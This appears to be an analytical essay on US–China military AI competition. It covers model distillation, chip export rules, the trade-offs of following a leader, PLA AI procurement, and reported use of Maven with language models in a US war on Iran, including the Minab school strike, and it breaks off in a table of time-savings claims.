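Distillation lets a developer learn from a model whose parameters are secret. The developer sends a stronger "teacher" model a very large number of questions, records the answers and any reasoning it can extract, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar output. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) explains that this imitation replaces much of the slow, expensive search for patterns in raw data. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent about $600 using this method to teach a small model to follow instructions.

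Distillation now seems to happen on an industrial scale. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to create K3. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its own architecture.

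If the accusation is right, it may help explain K3's uneven abilities, as The Decoder suggests. A student model learns mainly what the collected answers cover, and safeguards on the public versions of American models block much dangerous cyber work. For the same reason, distillation would not give China whatever the Pentagon has added to its own versions from classified data, unless someone could also query those versions.

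### What slows a follower down

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers have repeatedly found ways round the limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, responded by designing the H800, a slightly weaker chip just within the limits. Swanson and Tobin report that Washington took about a year to ban it, and Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime. In early 2025, a model that DeepSeek had trained on H800s rivalled the best American products. Smugglers supplied more chips, and other developers rented chips in foreign data centres.

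Chip shortages do more damage once a model is finished and many people want to use it. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese companies in 2025. It also links the shortage to the companies' practice of publishing their models, which lets foreign firms with more chips run them for customers. That does not help the PLA, which is unlikely to send its plans to foreign servers. The PLA would probably get priority for chips inside China, but it would need a great many to run agents all day for thousands of staff officers.

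A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power overseas. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to supply it to them, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) adds that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and that officials will consider each request separately.

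Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months, but a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. Z.ai's next flagship, due in November, may not appear until early 2027 or later, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. These reports rely on anonymous sources and appeared only days after the rule, so they mostly describe expected effects.

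Longer intervals between releases would increase China's average lag even if each new Chinese model were as close to the frontier at release. Suppose each of a developer's models matches the American frontier of six months earlier. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from 6 months to 12 before the next release and averages 9. If it releases one every year, the lag grows from 6 months to 18 and averages 12. China has several strong developers whose releases fall at different times, so the national lag would grow by less, unless the same rules delayed them all.

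Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation hurts sooner than limiting computing power, because developers use other models' outputs to refine a model they have already trained. Limits on computing power affect the next flagship model, which needs a huge initial training run. Reuters reports that Moonshot has already started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead and is looking for chips in Europe. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei, which has yet to show that its processors can sustain such long runs.

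### Models take months, armed forces take years

A half-year gap in models is short compared with the time a military needs to reorganise. The US Navy's plan to double its AI specialists, for example, runs until late 2029. Even a research prototype takes time. Meta introduced Llama in February 2023, and the paper describing ChatBIT appeared 13 months later, in March 2024.

Many people conclude from this that a model lead of a few months has little military value. Elbaum, who wants the Pentagon to protect its lead, concedes that access to the best models is only a necessary condition for an operational edge. But slow adoption does not cancel a lead if both sides are equally slow. The lead that counts in war is the lead in models plus the difference in adoption times:

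lead in use = model lag + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If the model lag is seven months and both militaries need two years to put a model to good use, the leader stays seven months ahead. If the leader needs two years and the follower only one, the follower is making good use of its model five months before the leader. If the leader needs one year and the follower three, the lead grows to 31 months. Adoption times can differ by years, so they usually matter more than the model lag. How the PLA buys and tests AI may therefore matter more than Kimi K4's release date.

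Once both militaries have working systems that can load new models, replacing a model takes days or weeks, as the Pentagon's same-day access to Gemini 3.5 Flash showed. The lag between their models then becomes most of the remaining lead. Elbaum proposes lengthening that lag by giving the Pentagon exclusive use of breakthrough models before their public release.

A lead of a few months matters most in cyber operations, which need little reorganisation and no movement of forces. If a military's model can find and exploit software flaws that its rival's model cannot, it might enter the rival's networks and leave a hidden way back in, which could still be useful after the rival has a comparable model. The leader's engineers can use the same model to find flaws in their own software and repair them before the rival finds them. K3's results suggest that the American lead is large in this area.

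### Could short leads add up?

A rival that stays seven months behind can still fall further behind in capability if progress speeds up. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lead is worth 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now" even though K3's lag, which he puts at about six months, is shorter than before.

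AI-driven research could widen the gap further. American and Chinese developers both report that their models already speed up their own research. If this doubled the frontier's pace to 28 points a year, a seven-month lead would amount to 16 points. But the follower would get the same acceleration seven months later if it could use an equally good model as effectively as the leader had. The lag in months would grow only if the follower progressed more slowly than the leader had at the same stage, for example because it had fewer chips for experiments or because the leader kept its best models private and the follower couldn't distil them.

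Horowitz judged it unlikely that any country would get so far ahead in artificial general intelligence that it could secure its position before others caught up, though his article was about much narrower systems. The record so far supports his view. Epoch's estimate of the Chinese lag in November 2026 was about the same as its average for 2023 to 2025, even though models had begun to help with research. But that record comes from a period when Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad and distil American models fairly freely. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's chip industry, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain the training Chinese developers need.

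## What can a close follower gain by waiting?

A military that stays half a year or more behind its rival takes a risk, so it needs to gain something in return. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) explains that imitators have traditionally saved much of the leader's research spending and avoided its mistakes, including projects that were never technically possible. They can then spend the savings on improving the technology, and sometimes they end up ahead. In 1905, for instance, the Japanese navy mostly sailed British-built warships. It bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

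Other militaries can also learn from the US experience with generative AI and skip developing their own language models. The US military tried building its own chatbots, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, and learned that developing a military language model is prohibitively expensive, according to IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*, an analysis from an Indian defence research institute. By the time such a model is ready, commercial models have advanced further.

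### How much does waiting save?

Suppose the leader tries ten uses of generative AI at $100 million each, and three of them prove useful. A follower that can see which three worked needs to pay only for those. But both also need data centres, usable data and trained staff, which might cost each of them $2 billion.

| | Groundwork | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
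| Follower that can see what worked | $2.0 billion | $0.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Follower that also repeats three failures | $2.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.6 billion |

The well-informed follower saves 70 percent of the cost of trials but only 23 percent of the total cost. If it can't tell some of the failures from the successes, the total saving falls to 13 percent. Real savings could be smaller. In the Pentagon's 2027 request, data centres cost almost seven times as much as building AI into existing systems, so saving 70 percent of the cost of building it in would cut the two combined by only 9 percent. A follower could also postpone the data centres and buy better chips later for the same money, but it would then be less ready to adopt anything.

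The American and Japanese navies overtook Britain, the inventor of the aircraft carrier, but they did not learn its best use by waiting. A navy that had waited for Britain to demonstrate that use would have learned to spot for battleships and missed the mobile airfield that the Americans and Japanese developed. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz distinguishes a new technology from a military innovation, which is a major change in how a force organises itself and fights. The United States and Japan followed Britain in adopting the carrier, but had to work out the innovation for themselves and were the first to do so.

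A follower can also design countermeasures, which are often much cheaper than the systems they are meant to defeat. In Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, the interviewer's example is China's anti-ship missiles. Each costs roughly a million dollars or less, while the newest American carrier costs over $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepts the point but notes that leaders can also impose costs on followers. The American B-1 bomber, for instance, forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences. He also points out that China is building its own carriers, which suggests that it does not think missiles are enough. A countermeasure can cancel the leader's advantage without giving the follower the same capability.

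A countermeasure to generative AI might be as simple as a convincing forgery. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, describes Chinese military researchers' fear that rivals will use generative AI to mislead Chinese analysts with fake technical documents. China could use similar forgeries against an American system that summarises open sources. The longer the leader uses such a system, the more chances the follower has to learn which sources it relies on.

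### What does waiting cost?

A follower is weaker than the leader until it catches up, which matters if a war or crisis comes in the meantime. If the chance of war were 3 percent a year, the chance of war during a two-year lag would be about 6 percent, and during a seven-month lag less than 2 percent. Many governments might accept that risk in return for a more reliable system. But the lag can raise the chance of war, because a leader that expects its advantage to fade has a reason to use it soon.

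The follower also misses the experience that comes from use. Germany needed only three to five years to copy HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete in 1906. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells hit, compared with 2.3 percent of German ones. German fire was excellent at first and got worse as the day went on, while British gunnery improved. Gilli and Gilli conclude that the two sides had similar technology but the British had better drill, tactics and experience. A military can download a language model, much as Germany copied a ship, but the download doesn't include the leader's records of which answers turned out to be wrong, or the habits the leader's officers formed from seeing them.

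Finally, what a follower gains depends on what it can observe and whether its institutions will act on it. The US Air Force published the results of its planning experiments along with their main weaknesses, so Chinese analysts could learn from them for free. They are much less likely to learn how a system performs on classified data. Even with good information, a follower may not act. The German navy had known about the British concept since 1903, but its yards kept producing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared that more expensive ships would break up the political coalition that paid for his fleet.

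### When copying fails

Following can go badly. The Soviet Union failed for decades with carriers, but its computers are a closer parallel to AI. In the 1970s the Soviet bloc modelled its RYAD computers on IBM's 360 series, hoping to save time and money. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* found that the effort was at least three years behind schedule. In another assessment, the CIA put the technology in Soviet military and industrial computing roughly ten years behind the West's, and did not expect the armed forces to be able to use RYAD machines for command and control until the 1980s.

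Copying also made the Soviet bloc dependent on IBM's choices because, as the CIA noted, its future computers had to stay compatible with the IBM architecture it had adopted. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), officials also restricted access to computers because they worried that people might use them against the regime, so few people gained first-hand experience. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind during the 1980s, even though it was acquiring Western and Japanese equipment legally and illegally.

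Gilli and Gilli think such failures have become more likely because weapons are now so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An imitator now needs specialised laboratories, machine tools and test facilities to use a stolen design. For example, Soviet spies obtained information on making the US Navy's quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

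Much of the necessary knowledge was never written down. The US Navy struggled for ten years and spent more than $90 million to reproduce a material in its own nuclear warheads, because the records were poor and most of the experts had left. Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. They judged that the Chinese aircraft was still inferior twenty years after the programme began, despite extensive cyber espionage.

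Gilli and Gilli's evidence ends in 2018 and concerns hardware, so it does not apply directly to language models. An open-weight model is a finished product that works as well on a follower's computers as on its developer's. They also argue that civilian industry no longer helps much in making advanced weapons, but generative AI comes mostly from civilian companies. They blame software for most of the delays in advanced weapons, and models that write software may ease that problem for everyone.

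Their argument applies better to a complete military system. Software that proposes targets has to work with many sensors, databases and radio networks, and a small incompatibility can spoil the result. The people who built it also know things about its failures that aren't in any manual. A follower should therefore expect to copy the model quickly but take longer to copy the system around it.

### What is the PLA trying to buy?

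The PLA's purchasing documents give the best public view of how it approaches these choices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a language model to help find and translate the documents, then read many themselves, concentrating on command, communications, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

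The PLA asked for decision-support systems, which analyse information and propose options to a human commander. Some would predict political events from news and social media, and one would help a commander control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many requests were for software to combine data from different sensors and find ships, submarines or satellites. Others covered cyber defence, translation, and a deepfake system with a library of source material in at least ten languages. The requests cover both generative AI and older techniques such as image recognition.

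Most of the projects were small, none was for a major weapons system, and the PLA often wanted results within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is running experiments and does not expect all of them to succeed. Such experiments let it find out cheaply what works without waiting for the Americans. The PLA also wants suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry, though many of its requests exclude companies less than three years old. It made exceptions, asking for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

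The study covers only unclassified requests, and Probasco and colleagues have no information on how well the products worked or which ones the PLA adopted. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers didn't cite individual ones because they are sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check the findings.

Haver looked more narrowly at generative AI in Chinese military intelligence. She found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the purchasing records of the PLA and China's defence industry, but only three likely attempts to buy it for intelligence work. These were a service to collect and analyse internet data, a system to detect early signs of infectious disease, and a set of tools for a shipbuilding institute that studies foreign science and technology. Another 15 projects were plausible but too vaguely described to confirm. Patents show greater ambitions. A state-owned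 arms research institute, for example, designed a model that would learn from five kinds of intelligence, including intercepted signals and reports from human sources.

The PLA can react quickly to a new model. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the company's name first appeared in military purchasing records in February. Haver counted more than 150 mentions by late May, although some were in the same documents. The mentions show interest and perhaps orders, but they give little indication of how much the PLA used the models.

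Chinese researchers also study American practice. In May 2024, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences published a review of how the United States was testing and organising military generative AI, and the problems it had met. The review covered a 2023 project to collect and analyse open-source intelligence, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology. Another team at the academy had already advised introducing generative AI gradually and evaluating the results, in keeping with the PLA's wider doubts about trust and control.

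### Following, leading or betting?

The PLA is mostly making selective bets. It follows the United States in some respects. It studies American trials and has used American models, and Maven is an American precedent for the decision-support systems it has requested. But the PLA published all the requests that CSET studied about a year or more before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, so it was not waiting to see how that platform turned out.

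In other areas the PLA is seeking capabilities different from those the Americans have. Probasco and colleagues found that it persistently emphasizes countering American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. The PLA has particular reason to want better submarine detection, because American submarines are harder to find than its own and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. If one of these projects succeeded, China would be the first mover in a capability very important to it, even while its language models remained behind.

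Buying many small experiments lets the PLA put off its largest commitments. This approach differs from pure following because the PLA pays for its own failures, and from trying to lead everywhere because no single investment is very large. This judgement is based on public documents, and a large classified programme would change it.

### Do constraints make a military adapt faster?

Some analysts think that a military with fewer resources can have an advantage. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that sanctions and the pressure of war pushed Russia towards weapons it could make cheaply and change quickly. His main example is the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it). A Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and open-source trackers had documented about 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. When operators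 reported a problem, the manufacturer's engineers responded within weeks. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years to get from concept to deployment.

Ruzic is probably right that short feedback loops matter, but the evidence that constraints caused the improvement is weak. Russia claims that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets, and Ruzic acknowledges that secrecy limits what outsiders can verify about failures. The article also overstates the Lancet's cost advantage. It compares a hypothetical $30 million American Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets, or $300,000 per target, with a $30,000 munition that destroys one. At Russia's claimed hit rate, each hit would cost about $39,000. At half that rate, each would cost about $77,000, plus a share of the cost of the reconnaissance drone that found the target. The munition would still be cheaper, but by a factor of about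 four instead of ten.

A simpler explanation for Russia's speed is that it was at war. Ruzic compares Russia's wartime practice with Western peacetime procurement, so the effect of scarcity is hard to separate from the effect of fighting. Ruzic calls Ukraine the fastest-adapting military AI system in the world, yet Ukraine has had help from wealthy backers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded its Bumblebee drones, which had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. In both countries, engineers heard from the front constantly and could change a design without years of paperwork.

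Despite sanctions, Russia still depended on the leader's technology, using smuggled Nvidia modules for the Lancet drone's autonomous targeting. The Lancet is also a poor guide to generative AI, since recognising a vehicle in a video is a much narrower task than helping a headquarters plan. A failed strike is usually obvious within minutes, whereas a staff may never find out that it chose a bad plan. The lesson that still applies is that a follower needs a way to get quick, honest feedback in peacetime. The PLA's three- to six-month projects could provide that feedback if officers report failures candidly.

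### States that cannot afford to lead

Most countries cannot realistically lead in frontier models because training one costs too much. Adapting an open-weight model, as Chinese researchers did with Llama, is much cheaper. IDSA concludes that "civil–military fusion", meaning work with commercial developers, is the only safe path for armed forces. It is writing about militaries in general and does not describe an Indian policy of close following, but the Indian Navy is running a modest experiment with Samvaad.ai, a chatbot that retrieves information from large datasets.

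A middle power also has an easier target than China does. India, for example, does not need to match the United States, because its armed forces plan mainly for conflicts with Pakistan and China. It can learn from the mistakes of both leading powers and adopt what suits its own borders and seas. It might do well with a few narrow applications, such as translating intercepted messages or answering maintenance questions. IDSA relays a warning that haste will produce only such narrow tools, instead of technology based on a full understanding of war. That worry is reasonable for a superpower, but a state with a small budget may be better off with a few narrow tools that work.

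India's harder problem is choosing a supplier. An American company might withdraw access to its model in a crisis, or Washington might order it to. A Chinese open-weight model would avoid that risk, but India would have to check a rival's product for hidden weaknesses before relying on it. An Indian model would probably be less capable, but India would control it. If Grossman and Goldman are right about "good enough" models, that could be a sensible trade.

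### What does close following require?

While it waits, a close follower needs to prepare data that a new model can use on the day it arrives. Haver describes complaints from PLA researchers that they have too little specialised text for training and that state secrets are difficult to use. The follower also needs enough computing power to run whatever it adopts. The PLA's requests for Nvidia and AMD chips suggest that its readiness still depends partly on American hardware.

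Trained staff are harder to obtain than either. Probasco and colleagues think that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. Yet these officers would have to notice when the software was wrong and overrule it. Buying a better model does not solve this, so a follower has to start training its officers well before it knows which systems they will use.

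The follower also needs to have trials under way, because they show where its own data and procedures fail. The PLA looks well prepared in this respect, but there is much less evidence that anyone in it has the authority to turn a successful trial into a standard tool quickly. Doing so means finding money outside the normal budget cycle and ordering units to change how they work. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to take drones from concept to large-scale fielding in 18 to 24 months, which Ruzic presents as fast. If the PLA takes that long to expand a successful three-month experiment, the expansion will delay it more than its half-year lag in models.

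## What has wartime use shown so far?

Most of the evidence for moving first comes from forecasts and exercises, but the US-Israeli war on Iran has now added evidence from a real campaign. When the war began on 28 February 2026, the US military was already using a large language model in its main targeting software. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab.

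### How Maven turns intelligence into strikes

The targeting software is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program from the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and lets people plan and order strikes on one screen. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

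Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) divides American targeting into six steps. With the details that CSIS gives about the software, they run roughly like this:

1. A commander asks for options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places to avoid, such as schools. Maven's image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
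3. A specialist matches targets with weapons. Maven compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff send orders to the units, then use Maven to watch the strike and assess the damage.

Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target.

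Much of this software is older than large language models. Palantir added Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in late 2024. Staff can ask a language model questions in ordinary English, give it documents to analyse, or have it look for patterns in thousands of detections.

Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using Maven and Claude together to rank targets such as radar stations or missile batteries by priority. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that does not recommend targets directly. All three could be right if Claude mostly sorted and described targets that people or other software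 had found. Sorting targets would still affect decisions, because a busy officer looks first at the top of the list.

Manson (2026) reports in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that Central Command's spokesman said its AI tools do not make targeting decisions. She also reports that Claude had become central to the Iran operations, according to people familiar with them.

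The Pentagon later gave some of the credit to a different model. In June its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn court statement that Maven had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and cited the efficiency of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that Stanley was opposing a lawsuit that could have cut power to xAI's data centre. In March, however, CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* described Claude as the only large model that had so far worked on the Pentagon's classified systems. Manson's sources said that Maven had several language models, so Grok may have played some part, but its share of the credit for the first 96 hours is doubtful.

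### The Minab school strike

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the first day of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the deaths at 156, including 120 children. Other counts run as high as 175.

The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry anonymously told the reporters about a series of missed chances to prevent the strike.

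The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility when staff loaded it into Maven, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

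The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The teams' work includes checking who is present at a proposed target, but nobody from them reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake.

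Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, though, Palantir gave Maven a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. Palantir may have had no duty to provide this check before February, but it was evidently able to build one within months.

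Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike at a school in Iran. The company cannot see exactly how the military uses its models. He added that a human makes the final decision and that he thinks the military followed this principle (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*). He may well be right, but the principle offered little protection in this case, because the people approving the strike relied on the same outdated record as the software.

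According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that human error was to blame and that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. The later account adds heavy reliance on AI but doesn't contradict this. People failed to update a database, and the software helped other people act on the outdated information before anyone noticed. The same outdated record could have led to children's deaths in an earlier war. No public evidence shows that Claude in particular contributed.

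The Pentagon began its full investigation of the Iran school strike in March. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released the findings as of 26 November. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. A United Nations fact-finding mission has concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding but could support a case in an international court.

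A later incident, if the reporting is right, is a clearer case of AI error. CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe, falsely, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were already moving to force a search of the ship when the mistake came to light. One source thought the episode had nearly started a war, according to Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article.

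### Did AI produce the tempo?

American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. In his May testimony to Congress, the Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven and a related data platform with making this possible (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, then roughly 1,000 over the next three days, or about 330 a day. They averaged about 320 a day over the remaining 34 days. The first day's total was higher at least partly because planners had prepared a target list beforehand and could launch a massed attack.

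Software does not seem to have set the later pace of strikes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a recent book about Maven for the claim that Maven has reached 5,000 targets in a single day. The number of strikes is limited by the number of targets that staff can prepare or the number of attacks that the force can carry out, whichever is smaller. If aircraft and missiles can make 330 attacks a day, software that raises the staff's output from 100 targets a day to 1,000 more than triples the number of strikes. Raising output again to 5,000 does not increase strikes any further.

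Comparisons with earlier wars also give different impressions of how much Maven added. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening assault as nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. The 2003 force had no Maven, so the tenfold figure can hardly describe the number of strikes, though it may describe the speed of targeting.

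Iran had no comparable system and was badly outmatched in the air. American aircraft largely neutralised its air defences within 100 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. A force with stealth bombers, cruise missiles and control of the sky could have struck many targets even with older software.

The best evidence that Maven itself made a difference comes from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That is an impressive saving in staff, even allowing for the difference between an exercise and a war. But the exercises took place largely before Claude joined Maven, so they are weak evidence of what Claude added. An anonymous official from the agency that analyses American satellite imagery has estimated that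 image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. CSIS repeats the estimate without explaining how the official arrived at it.

Better records could separate these causes. The military could check whether aircraft were waiting for approved targets or the reverse. Faster targeting would have produced more strikes only if aircraft were waiting. To isolate the language model's effect, the military could have the same staff work through matched sets of targets with and without it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has also created a rough natural experiment, because Central Command has to replace Claude while keeping the rest of Maven. If the command's output and error rate barely change, Claude was probably not essential. The military would also need independent damage assessments, because a faster staff might also be making more mistakes.

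Striking targets quickly has not won the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Iran has hit at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites, according to a CBS News analysis cited in The Daily Beast's *‘60 Minutes’ Exposes Shock Scale of Trump’s War Humiliation*. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that on the second day of the war, an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Iran also hit back at the technology by firing drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

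The war is relevant to the argument for moving first because it shows that a powerful military can use generative AI in a large campaign. Stanley credits this to seven years of work that began with Project Maven in 2017. The project did not have Claude for most of that time, so access to a model was not the main achievement. The war does not show how much a seven-month lead over China would be worth, because Iran was not following closely behind.

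### Drone autonomy is mostly a different technology

The war in Ukraine has produced far more combat experience with AI, but most of it is with image-recognition models. Developers train these models on labelled pictures to locate and identify objects such as tanks. A drone can carry a small model and use it to steer towards a target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot.

Even this narrow job is difficult. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time. These figures are useful for judging Maven's yellow boxes, but almost useless for judging how well a language model advises a headquarters.

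### How many people use GenAI.mil?

Outside the war, the Pentagon's strongest claim to be a first mover is the rapid adoption of GenAI.mil. But the usual comparison of 80,000 users at launch with 1.5 million in June 2026 mixes two different groups. MeriTalk quotes Stanley as saying about 80,000 people across the department were using AI of any kind before the launch.

The larger figure is probably a running total. In April, a Pentagon official gave a figure of 1.2 million "discrete users" (DefenseScoop, 2026), which presumably means different people who had used the platform at least once. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* and The Decoder described the June figure as daily users, but DefenseScoop (2026) reported only that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform. The Chief Digital and AI Office (2026), the Pentagon office that Stanley leads,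 then announced that over 1.6 million people had used it in its first six months. A daily figure of 1.5 million would mean that about 94 percent of everyone who had ever tried the platform was using it every day, including weekends, which is not believable.

By September the total was 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month Stanley spoke of up to 2 million users a week, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a similar figure. For both the total and the weekly figure to be right, at least 300,000 people must have joined in about three weeks. This is possible because the Pentagon had just added ChatGPT and Grok, but a record week would overstate normal use. The figure in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) may be the best guide to how many people rely on the platform,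 depending on how the Pentagon defines a power user.

Much of what staff do on the platform is office work, such as writing memos, job descriptions, award recommendations and reports to Congress, and making slides. They also build AI agents, including one that searches federal law and one that answers questions about the law of armed conflict. Some early users doubted that the platform did much beyond this, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes complaints about errors and a lack of training. By May, the department had trained just over 30,000 people, about 2.5 percent of the platform's users at the time.

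Maven has fewer users, but they are closer to the fighting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that their number rose from over 50,000 in May to more than 100,000 in September. At one point during the war, they used about 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) in a day. For 50,000 people, that averages 400,000 tokens each, more than a heavy civilian user uses. Software that automatically feeds documents to the models probably accounted for much of this.

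None of these figures measures military effect. When Breaking Defense asked what this activity had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*).

The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that a machine-learning tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). That would be a real military effect, but proving it would require a comparison with similar flights that lacked the tool. Technical experts working alongside the staff who manage military transport also built dozens of prototype apps (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). This supports the argument that a military learns by using AI for real work, but the number of prototypes doesn't show whether supplies arrived sooner.

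### How much time does AI save?

Officials more often cite time saved. The two army examples in the table come from MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

| Task | Before | With AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting in the Iran war | Days | Seconds | Stanley |
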